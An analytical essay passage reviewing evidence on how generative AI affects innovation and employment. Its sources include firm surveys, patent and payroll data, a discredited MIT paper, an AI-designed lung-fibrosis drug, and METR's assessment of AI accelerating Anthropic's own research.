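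Even an accurate estimate of time saved can mislead, because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose an analyst at the stain firm asks AI to summarise 20 patents, which takes her an hour, including checking. Each summary would take 20 minutes by hand, so she reports saving five hours and 40 minutes. But without AI she would have summarised only the three most relevant patents, which would also have taken an hour. AI therefore saved her no time, but it gave her 17 more summaries, which may be worth a lot or nothing. If her manager cut her hours by the reported saving, she wouldn't have enough time for her other work.

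OpenAI could have settled much of this by comparing what the winners and losers of its lottery for places went on to finish. It received more than 13,000 applications for the programme, covering up to 65,000 researchers, and drew the first 10,000 places by lottery among eligible applicants, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Applicants who lost the draw wanted the tool as much as those who won, so the comparison would come close to a randomised trial, although some of the losers would have paid for a chatbot themselves. Liao and colleagues, by contrast, studied only scientists who had access. OpenAI is giving places in the next round to the first eligible applicants, so that round won't offer the same comparison.

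The participants' optimism should be read with the same caution. Ninety-eight per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had applied for free access to it. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a broader 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, and only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. That doesn't contradict the participants' expectations, which were about speed. Among the reasons OpenAI's scientists gave for their optimism, 52% were about finishing research tasks faster and only 23% about finding more promising questions.

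### What firms tell the Census Bureau

The largest survey of AI in American firms comes from the US Census Bureau, which questions a sample of about 1.2 million businesses in rotation. From November 2025 to early 2026 the survey included extra questions on AI, and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of about 117,000 businesses in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. About 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. These firms employ 32% of workers, because large firms use AI more.

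Most of this use is outside the laboratory. Among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT, while production is among the least common uses. The published summary gives no figure for research and development. Strategy and business development is the closest category to innovation, but it also includes much work unrelated to new products.

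In the survey, 66% of AI-using firms said that AI only augments workers' tasks, and 91% said that it does so at least in part. So at most 34% can have used AI to replace any tasks or create new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number, so at most about a tenth of AI-using firms can have replaced more than that. Only 2% of firms had AI-related cuts in employment.

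These shares count each firm equally, and most firms are small. A shop with four employees that saves a few hours a week can't cut a whole job. A company with a thousand designers can turn small savings per person into job cuts, but it has the same weight in the 2% as the shop. Only around 10% of the businesses responded, and the busiest or most cautious may be missing.

For innovators, the differences between firms matter more than the averages. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* compares firms by how they use AI. Those that had built it into more business functions, or had invested more in it operationally, were more likely to report cuts in employment. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to cuts after controlling for those two factors. Firms with broad AI use also tended to perform better commercially, so the cuts were probably not just a sign of firms in trouble.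 These findings are correlations, and a firm already planning to shrink may have bought AI to help it do so.

Comparisons over time are difficult because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and now it asks about any business function. The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, notes that the gap between the two measures can be large. A firm whose market researcher asks a chatbot about competitors counts as using AI under the new wording, but it might have answered no to the old one.

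Survey answers about replacement have also changed. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) analysed an earlier round of AI questions in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* and found that firms using AI often had it take over workers' tasks, though few reported job cuts even then. Common uses then included marketing automation and virtual agents, which do a job in a person's place. In the newer survey, the leading uses of generative AI are writing, searching for information and analysing documents, usually with a worker using the tool. The shift towards augmentation may therefore come from a different mix of tools and adopters, so it doesn't show that firms have changed their minds about replacing people.

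### Surveys of firms that innovate

Innovation surveys would be a better place to look. The research institute ZEW has surveyed German firms about innovation every year since 1993. In the latest full round, documented in Rammer and Schubert (2026), *Dokumentation zur Innovationserhebung 2025*, ZEW asked firms which AI methods they use in their products and business processes, who developed them, when they first used AI, and whether they use generative AI. These questions cover adoption, not whose work the AI does. But ZEW surveys the same firms repeatedly and also records their research staff and new products, so data from several rounds could show whether firms that adopt generative AI end up with fewer researchers.

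The survey of German firms also corrects a bias in studies of scientists. Between 2022 and 2024, 59% of the firms it covered had some innovation activity, but only 21% did any research and development. Most innovating firms therefore have no researchers for AI to replace or assist. Their innovators are engineers, marketers and owners, and scientists' usage logs contain little information about them.

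For the United States, the survey of innovation managers by Roberts and Candi is the closest match, although it dates from the months around ChatGPT's release. AI use averaged 4.48 in development, 4.34 in commercialisation and 4.28 in idea generation, on a scale where 4 means a firm uses AI on more than half of its projects and 5 means on all of them. The differences are statistically significant but small, and Roberts and Candi surveyed only managers whose firms already used AI at least sometimes. Use of generative AI did not differ significantly between stages. The chief executive of an IT services firm, whom they interviewed afterwards, thought AI was "better at refining ideas" than at coming up with them. Three years later, the academics in OpenAI's logs still asked for refinement more often than for new questions.

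Roberts and Candi set out to study augmentation rather than automation, so their questionnaire was unlikely to detect much replacement. Managers were more likely to choose "making employees' jobs more fulfilling" from a list of benefits for generative AI than for older kinds of AI, but the study did not survey the employees themselves.

Surveys that do ask about replacement have a different problem, because a manager can truthfully give more than one answer. For the stain firm's analyst who no longer sorts comments, both "augment" and "replace" are correct. If she leaves a year later and the firm doesn't fill her post, her manager may not count that as a job cut caused by AI.

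Some firms may also be reluctant to admit that they have replaced people. The Census Bureau keeps individual answers confidential, which gives firms less reason to hide this, but there is no direct measure of how reluctant they are. Scientists may be similarly reluctant to disclose AI use. Most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but few authors declare it, the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann says in 许's account. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's logs used AI to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid, and fewer might have admitted this in a questionnaire.

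A survey that lets respondents choose only "replace" or "assist" can miss part of their view. A hotel manager whom Roberts and Candi interviewed wanted AI for routine work such as paying invoices, and added "that means I need fewer people". He then said that the business was not cutting costs much, and that people would move to work that contributed more.

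## Company records of hiring, research spending and patents

Managers' answers about replacement depend on how they interpret the question. Payrolls, patent filings and payment records don't have that problem, and some of them cover several years, long enough for a firm to change whom it employs. But comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can mislead. Suppose the stain firm wins a contract with a national hardware chain and, in the same quarter, hires ten people and buys chatbot subscriptions for everyone. Its records show that it adopted AI and then grew, although the contract caused both. Researchers can reduce this problem in several ways, but none removes it completely.

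### Patents and predictive AI

The most detailed evidence on research inside firms concerns predictive AI. *AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, studied 2,600 listed American companies outside finance that each filed at least one patent between 2011 and 2021. It used a commercial database of the software at each company's sites, and counted a company as adopting AI in the year one of its sites first installed an AI product, such as TensorFlow, a toolkit for building machine-learning models. No company had adopted AI before 2016, and 518 had by 2021. All the patents predate ChatGPT, so the study can't show how chatbots affect research.

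Acharya and colleagues compared the companies that adopted in each year with companies that had not adopted by then, from five years before adoption to five years after. Three years after adoption, adopters filed about 19% more patents than if they had followed the other companies' trend. Later patents also cited theirs more often. Patents per inventor rose by nearly 18%, as did patents per dollar of research spending.

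Adopters spent more on R&D and named more people as inventors, including more who had never patented before. Their total employment and their operating costs relative to sales did not change detectably. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the workforce shifted towards research. If so, predictive AI complemented inventors, as in the example of the thousand dyes when the search would not have been worthwhile without AI.

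A higher count of inventors may not mean that a firm hired anyone, because the data count as an inventor anyone named on a patent the firm filed that year. If AI helps a chemist who has worked at a firm for six years finish her first patent, she is counted as a new inventor. A firm that patents more will therefore tend to show more inventors even if its research staff stays the same. If patents rose by 19% and patents per inventor by nearly 18%, the number of inventors would have grown only slightly, although the two estimates weight firms differently and need not fit together exactly. The rise in research spending is stronger evidence, but some of it may be pay for engineers who build the firm's AI systems, which a firm can count as research.

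Before adoption, the two groups' patenting followed similar trends, and a clear gap in the number of patents appeared only two years after adoption. That counts against the idea that firms bought AI because their research was already speeding up. But other changes could have coincided with adoption, such as a new research director buying AI and enlarging the laboratory in the same year. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the universities from which each firm recruited in 2010, some of which were strong in AI, much as Hampole and colleagues did. Most of the gains remained, but because a firm's 2010 recruiting ties are fixed, this version compares different firms with one another instead of each firm with its own past. The three-year estimate also comes only from firms that had adopted by 2018, which may have had the most to gain.

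Among firms that adopted generative AI, those with a single line of business gained more than diversified firms on several measures, such as the originality of their patents. Acharya and colleagues suggest this is because focused firms have cleaner data and deeper expertise. Technology firms gained about as much as others. Adopters' patents drew on a wider range of technical fields than before, though the year-by-year results show a clear rise only in patents that built mainly on knowledge the firm already had.

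An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024), measured firms' investment in AI by the share of their employees whose résumés list AI skills. Firms that invested more later sold more and employed more people, mainly because they brought out more new products. New products can add jobs by bringing in sales of their own, whereas making an existing product more cheaply adds jobs only if customers buy much more at the lower price.

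Babina and her co-authors found that employment rose, while Acharya and colleagues found no change. The difference may come from how they measured AI. Installing an AI product is a smaller step than hiring people to build AI. Expanding firms also hire more of most kinds of workers, including AI specialists, so counting specialists is more likely to pick out firms that were growing anyway.

### Money moved from freelancers to AI

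Firms usually pay for generative AI by subscription or by use, so payment records can show which firms bought it and when. Ramp, which processes business card and bill payments, has such records for thousands of American firms. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Ryan Stevens of Ramp used them to study whether AI replaced freelancers hired through online marketplaces. He compared firms by how much they had spent on those marketplaces before ChatGPT's release. Firms that had spent more adopted AI more and cut their freelance spending. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports that firms spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending.

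This is fairly direct evidence of replacement, and AI's low price explains why firms would want it. If the stain firm paid a freelancer $1,000 a month for label designs, it would spend $30 a month on AI at the same ratio. But the ratio doesn't show that AI did the freelancer's work. The firm might have dropped some designs, or given them to its own staff, who now had time for them. Firms that spent the most on freelancers in 2022 also had the most to cut when money became tighter, with or without AI.

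Freelancers are not on the payroll, so these losses don't appear in a firm's headcount. If the stain firm drops its freelance designer and hires a second in-house designer, employment data will show that it adopted AI and added a job.

### Heavy and light users

Kharazian and colleagues combined the payment records with workforce data from Revelio Labs, which reconstructs each firm's staff from online career profiles. The combined data cover 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. Adopters in the top third of AI spending per employee over those three months count as heavy users, and the rest as light users.

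| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| AI spending per employee per month | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in headcount over two years | −0.6% (could be chance) | +10.2% |
| Change in entry-level headcount | −1.7% (could be chance) | +12.0% |
| Change in engineers | −0.4% (could be chance) | +7.3% |
| Change in scientists | +3.2% (borderline) | +5.6% |

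The changes are measured against firms that would later adopt AI at the same intensity but had not yet done so. Firms that never adopted would be a poor comparison because adopters were already growing faster. In the year before adoption, the typical heavy user grew by 8.9%, compared with 1.6% for the typical firm that never adopted.

Comparing early adopters with later ones accounts for lasting differences between firms, but not for when a firm chooses to buy AI. About a third of adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of other firms. A start-up that has just raised money will probably buy software and hire people in the same few months. Heavy users' extra growth was close to zero in the month of adoption, about 7% after six months and about 21% after a year. Kharazian and colleagues attribute this rise to firms learning where AI helps, but a newly funded start-up that took a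 year to fill its vacancies would show the same pattern.

Two further signs suggest that the 10% is too high. In three of the eleven pre-adoption months tested, heavy users' headcount already differed significantly from that of the comparison firms. The definition of a heavy user may add to the problem, because it is based on AI spending divided by headcount just before adoption. A firm whose headcount was unusually low at that point, perhaps because several people had just left, is more likely to count as a heavy user. Replacing those people then counts as growth after adoption.

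The growth was also clear only among information firms, such as software and media companies, where heavy users' headcount rose by about 13%. It was close to zero in manufacturing and trade, so the stain firm and its chemists can't learn much from this about their own prospects.

Kharazian and colleagues, who all work for the two companies that supplied the data, find no evidence that adopting AI leads to layoffs. This finding seems right for small, growing technology firms. They also advise young people to choose an employer that uses AI over a similar one that doesn't, which assumes that AI caused the firms' growth.

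### What executives have noticed

Heavy users make up only about 8% of the firms in the Ramp data, so their outcomes are weak evidence about the typical firm. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the executives' firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives used AI for an hour and a half a week.

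This question is hard to answer because an executive has to guess how many people the firm would employ if AI did not exist. Even so, the survey and the payment data are compatible. If a small minority of firms use AI intensively and most pay only a few dollars per employee for it, most executives will have little effect on employment to report.

The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. These predictions are consistent, because a firm whose workers each produce 1.4% more but which sells only 0.8% more needs about 0.6% fewer workers, close to the 0.7% they predicted. Employees instead expected employment to rise by 0.5%. For a firm of 1,000 people the two forecasts are only 12 jobs apart, and neither group has much experience to base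 a forecast on.

### Start-ups built around AI

A new firm can design its workforce around AI, whereas an established firm that adopts AI still has the staff it hired before. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studies American start-ups that raised their first venture capital between 2020 and 2024, and others that went through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new companies. It classifies start-ups as AI-native if their founders built the company around AI, and compares them with other start-ups of the same industry and age.

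AI-native firms were 25% smaller. Engineers' share of their staff was 13% larger, while the shares of entry-level workers and of managers were each about 15% smaller. Investors valued the two groups about equally. The 25% gap comes from the Y Combinator companies, and in the broader sample it was 12%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

AI-native start-ups can employ fewer engineers than ordinary start-ups even when engineers make up a larger share of their staff. Suppose an ordinary start-up has 20 employees, of whom eight are engineers and five are entry-level. An AI-native start-up that differed from it by the average amounts would have 15 employees, with about seven engineers and three entry-level staff. The gap is proportionally much larger for entry-level staff than for engineers.

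Kim and Koning suggest two reasons for the gap. AI changes how people inside the firm work, and it can be part of what the firm sells. They find that putting AI into the product is a primary way for start-ups to grow without large teams. A start-up that sells an AI bookkeeping service, for example, doesn't need a bookkeeper for every twenty clients. The AI replaces work done by bookkeepers at other companies, who were never on the start-up's staff.

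According to the blogger Antoine Buteau, the workforce data for the Y Combinator firms date from January 2025. They compare different companies at one time, so they cannot show whether AI-native firms stay small or only hire more slowly. Founders who like small teams may also be drawn to AI. The valuations are less reassuring than they look, because investors in those years were keen on almost anything involving AI, and a high valuation reflects their hopes as well as the firm's sales.

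Start-ups can be smaller without employing fewer people in total if there are more of them. If start-ups are 25% smaller, an industry needs a third more of them to employ as many people, and if they are 12% smaller, it needs about 14% more. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that industries more exposed to generative AI formed 20% more start-ups than less exposed ones, which would make up for the 12% gap but not the 25% one. They also found that the new firms added jobs on balance, including in the occupations most exposed to AI. UNC Kenan-Flagler, the University of North Carolina's business school, reports research in which the new start-ups' jobs roughly made up for those lost at existing firms. Either way, engineers who can't find jobs at established firms may find them at start-ups.

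### Young workers in exposed jobs

In the payment data, heavy AI users add entry-level staff, while AI-native firms employ few entry-level workers. The largest body of evidence comes from payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and tracked employment by age at a fixed set of firms.

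Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations therefore fell 19% relative to that of their peers. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment at these firms grew.

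Firms hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs but did not lay off more of them than before, so the loss fell on people who were not hired. This fits the simulations in *Displacement Is Endogenous*.

Software developers are the occupation closest to innovation in the published data. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 20%, while adverts for developers have risen by 15%, mostly for senior and AI-related jobs. In October 2026, the payroll dashboard run by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP showed that the number of older developers had grown. Across all occupations exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in July was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline (Richardson, ADP's chief economist, in *Canaries Dashboard*).

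Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the way people use AI matters, using Anthropic's data on whether users of its model Claude hand over a task completely or work on it with the model. In occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, young workers' employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of such use. Where users mostly work with the model, there was no clear pattern for the young, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. This is some of the best evidence that automation and augmentation affect demand for workers differently. As Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb warn, automation can also open a job to more people, but so far the young don't seem to have benefited from that.

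Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused, and their own checks support that caution. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap falls to about 9 points when they compare occupations with a similar share of graduates, and to 8 points, which could be due to chance, when they also account for remote work and interest rates.

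This result has two possible explanations. Employers may have become less keen on new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and graduates happen to work in jobs exposed to AI. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap between the groups also fluctuated during the pandemic, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

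### Why the studies of junior staff disagree

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reviews studies that measure whether a firm actually uses AI, and their results conflict. Using American résumés and job adverts, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that junior employment falls sharply at firms that adopt AI, while senior employment hardly changes. Humlum and Vestergaard find a similar pattern by age in Denmark, but it is the same whether or not employers encourage AI use. Lambert and Schindler find that firms hire fewer juniors into jobs exposed to AI and that remote work can explain this, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance.

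Part of the conflict with the Ramp study comes from the word "entry-level". Kharazian and colleagues use it for the two lowest of seven seniority grades, which include about half of the staff at firms that never adopted AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 are only 7.4% of the payroll sample. A firm that hired a 40-year-old sales assistant and no graduates would still increase its entry-level headcount.

The studies also cover different firms. The payroll sample includes only firms that ADP served throughout the period, so it excludes companies founded after the period began and leans towards large employers. The heavy users in the Ramp data are mostly small and fast-growing. Junior jobs may therefore be moving from large, established firms to small, young ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists when they include firms that open or close.

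Most employees in the Ramp data work for light users of AI. Before adoption, light users had about 397,000 entry-level employees in total and heavy users about 16,500. A 12% rise at heavy users is roughly 2,000 jobs. The estimated 1.7% fall at light users could easily be chance, but if it were real and applied equally to large and small firms, it would amount to nearly 7,000 jobs. Entry-level workers' share of staff did fall at light users, by half a percentage point. An average that weights each firm equally can therefore show junior employment rising at heavy users while the total number of junior jobs falls.

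Finally, a firm can hire fewer juniors because of AI without buying much of it. It might leave a post empty because it expects next year's tools to do the work. It would then count as a non-adopter or light user in payment data, even though AI affected its hiring. Such anticipation could produce the Danish result, in which employers' attitudes to AI make no difference, but so could a cause unrelated to AI. An experiment that randomly gives some firms help with adopting AI, like the one with 515 start-ups in *Mapping AI into Production*, could separate the effect of AI from a firm's existing growth, though it would miss the effects of anticipation outside the experiment.

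### How few of these records identify researchers

Innovators are a small part of most firms, and nearly all these studies count other employees along with them. The executive survey covered total employment. Kim and Koning's engineers include people who maintain existing software as well as people who invent. Acharya and colleagues come closest to isolating research staff, but they count only inventors named on patents, which seldom list market researchers or packaging designers.

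The Ramp study counts scientists separately and finds that their numbers rose by 5.6% at heavy users. But the firms averaged only 27 employees, so many probably had no scientist at all. Because a percentage rise from zero is undefined, the researchers added one to each count before taking logarithms. A firm that goes from no scientists to one therefore contributes a log change of 0.69. The average log change was 0.054, which would result if one firm in 13 hired its first scientist and the other 12 hired none. The finding is better evidence that some start-ups added a scientist than that laboratories grew by about 5%.

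For young researchers, the kind of work they do may matter more than their job title. *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, a survey experiment from November 2026, described extra work to firms, randomly varied its complexity, and asked how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. It concludes that complexity lowers the risk of replacement. A junior chemist who has to work out why a dye fails in the rain would therefore be at less risk than a junior analyst who sorts comments. However, the firms were describing what they would do, and the tasks they consider too complex for AI will change as the tools improve.

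The payroll records could test this, since they cover more than 730 occupations by age. The Stanford dashboard charts developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides, but not chemists, industrial designers or market researchers.

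## Reports from single companies and laboratories

Reports from inside a single laboratory can show which parts of the inventing process AI took over and what the researchers did afterwards. Payroll records can't show this because they rarely identify researchers. But outsiders usually can't check laboratory reports, and the best-known one about AI and research turned out to be unreliable.

### A result that nobody should use

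In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He described a large American company where some materials scientists had an AI tool that proposed new compounds. He claimed that teams with the tool discovered more materials, filed more patents and developed more products, while the scientists' work shifted from thinking of compounds to judging them. *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

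After a confidential review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. According to an editor's note on Good on Paper's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), the online archive that hosted the paper later removed it, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics requirements.

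Student privacy law prevents MIT from disclosing what its review found, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the paper, if any, are sound. Its figures still circulate, but readers cannot rely on them. The Decoder lists them as 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

Toner-Rodgers's account was easy to believe because it matched the theory that judgement becomes the scarce input when candidates are easy to generate. Other evidence does suggest such a shift. Scientists told Google that their backlogs of untested hypotheses had grown, and many programmers now spend more time reviewing code. Toner-Rodgers's paper is not evidence for or against the shift.

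### A drug for scarred lungs

The drug rentosertib is a sounder case, because doctors have tested it against a placebo. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Ren and colleagues described its origin in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024. Software identified an enzyme called TNIK as a target, the protein that a drug acts on. A generative model then proposed molecules that might block it. The company went from looking for a target to choosing a molecule for formal safety testing in about 18 months.

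Ren and colleagues describe the search for the target as predictive AI, but in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper on the drug's first trial in patients, Xu and colleagues credit the target's discovery to generative AI. The molecule is therefore a safer example than the target of what generative AI contributed.

| Step | Who or what did the work |
|---|---|
| Rank possible targets | Software |
| Choose a target and check it in cells and animals | Scientists and laboratory staff |
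| Propose molecules | Generative software |
| Choose, make and test molecules | Chemists and biologists, with laboratory machines |
| Phase 1 trial, for safety | 78 healthy volunteers and trial staff |
| Phase 2a trial, 12 weeks | 71 patients and their doctors |
| Phase 3 trial, which began in September 2026 | Patients, doctors and, at the end, regulators |

After 12 weeks in the Phase 2a trial, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The groups were small and the margins of error overlap. The trial mainly tested safety, and the larger Phase 3 trial must test whether the drug works. Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient in that trial had received a dose, and quoted the lead investigator as expecting approval to take three to four years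 if all goes well.

Insilico announced its chosen molecule in February 2021, and the drug took another five and a half years to reach Phase 3. If approval takes three and a half more, the whole project will have lasted about ten and a half years. The design stage, which AI sped up, took one and a half of those years, so even instant design would have brought the drug to patients only 18 months sooner. AI may well have saved chemists a great deal of work on this molecule, but each additional molecule that reaches trials creates work for nurses, doctors and statisticians.

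Even a successful Phase 3 trial would not show that AI designs better drugs than chemists do, because companies publicise the candidates that advance. If one in ten molecules that enter trials succeeds, regardless of who designed them, a company with ten AI-designed molecules will on average have one success to announce. A comparison would also need the failures, and the hours and money spent on each project. Rentosertib does show that a molecule from a generative model can reach a Phase 3 trial, which people could reasonably doubt a few years ago.

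### AI companies as their own customers

AI developers can test most of their ideas on computers, so AI can take over longer stretches of their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

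Thomas Kwa of METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with experienced developers, considers how work other than coding could limit the gain from AI. If this other work took half of engineers' time and every project needed the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, engineers could at most double their useful output, even if coding took no time. For the whole eightfold increase in code to be useful, the other work must have taken no more than an eighth of their time. Otherwise, AI must have sped up the other work too, or much of the new code must be worth less than the old. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.

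Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. No manager would have assigned anyone to that, so the fixes replaced no one.

Anthropic also tested Claude on research itself, with results that depended on how much of the problem people had already defined:

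- When researchers gave Claude code that trains a small model and asked for the fastest correct version, its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
- On an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.
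- Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. An AI judge preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for that of April 2026.

The last test makes the models look better than they are, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had made a mistake. The improvement over time is more informative. It suggests that AI is also becoming able to choose the next experiment, which Anthropic counts among people's remaining strengths. The company says people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

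AI also replaces some of the help that colleagues used to give each other. An Anthropic employee said people used to ask one another for small favours, such as getting a script to run. Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but the employee described each request to it as "a lost bid for human collaboration". At Procter & Gamble, AI similarly took over most of what a partner contributed to a proposal. The help at Anthropic was informal, so job counts wouldn't show its loss.

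### An outside estimate of the speed-up

Anthropic sells Claude and uses it as the judge in some of its measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore carries more weight than Anthropic's own measurements. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

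Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that, since October 2025, Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. It had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

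METR's staff guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They are confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model. The people whose work AI has sped up most are still needed for that work. METR's staff report that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers at the company saw early signs that it soon might.

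Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important issue, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so readers cannot see METR's reasons.

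A company's public statements are an even weaker guide. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a share-sale filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models,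 rather than what it had observed from current ones. A company has reasons to look fast to investors and slow to regulators, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

Staff surveys have the same weakness as other self-reports. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the typical respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though the company thinks the actual increase was somewhat smaller. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions badly.

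### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use it. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
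2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then be four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing. Cotra's rough figure for late 2026 is ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

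Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved the same.

The second step depends on the elasticity, which Cotra assumes. The table uses the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and holds the computing power for experiments constant.

| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Labour needed to double research output |
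|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 times as much |
| 1 | 4 times as much |
| 0.75 | 4.9 times as much |
| 0.5 or less | No amount is enough |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each firm's computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that when labour becomes twice as expensive relative to computing, a laboratory uses about six times as much computing per employee. On this estimate, labour and computing are close substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce machines by planning experiments better or running smaller ones.

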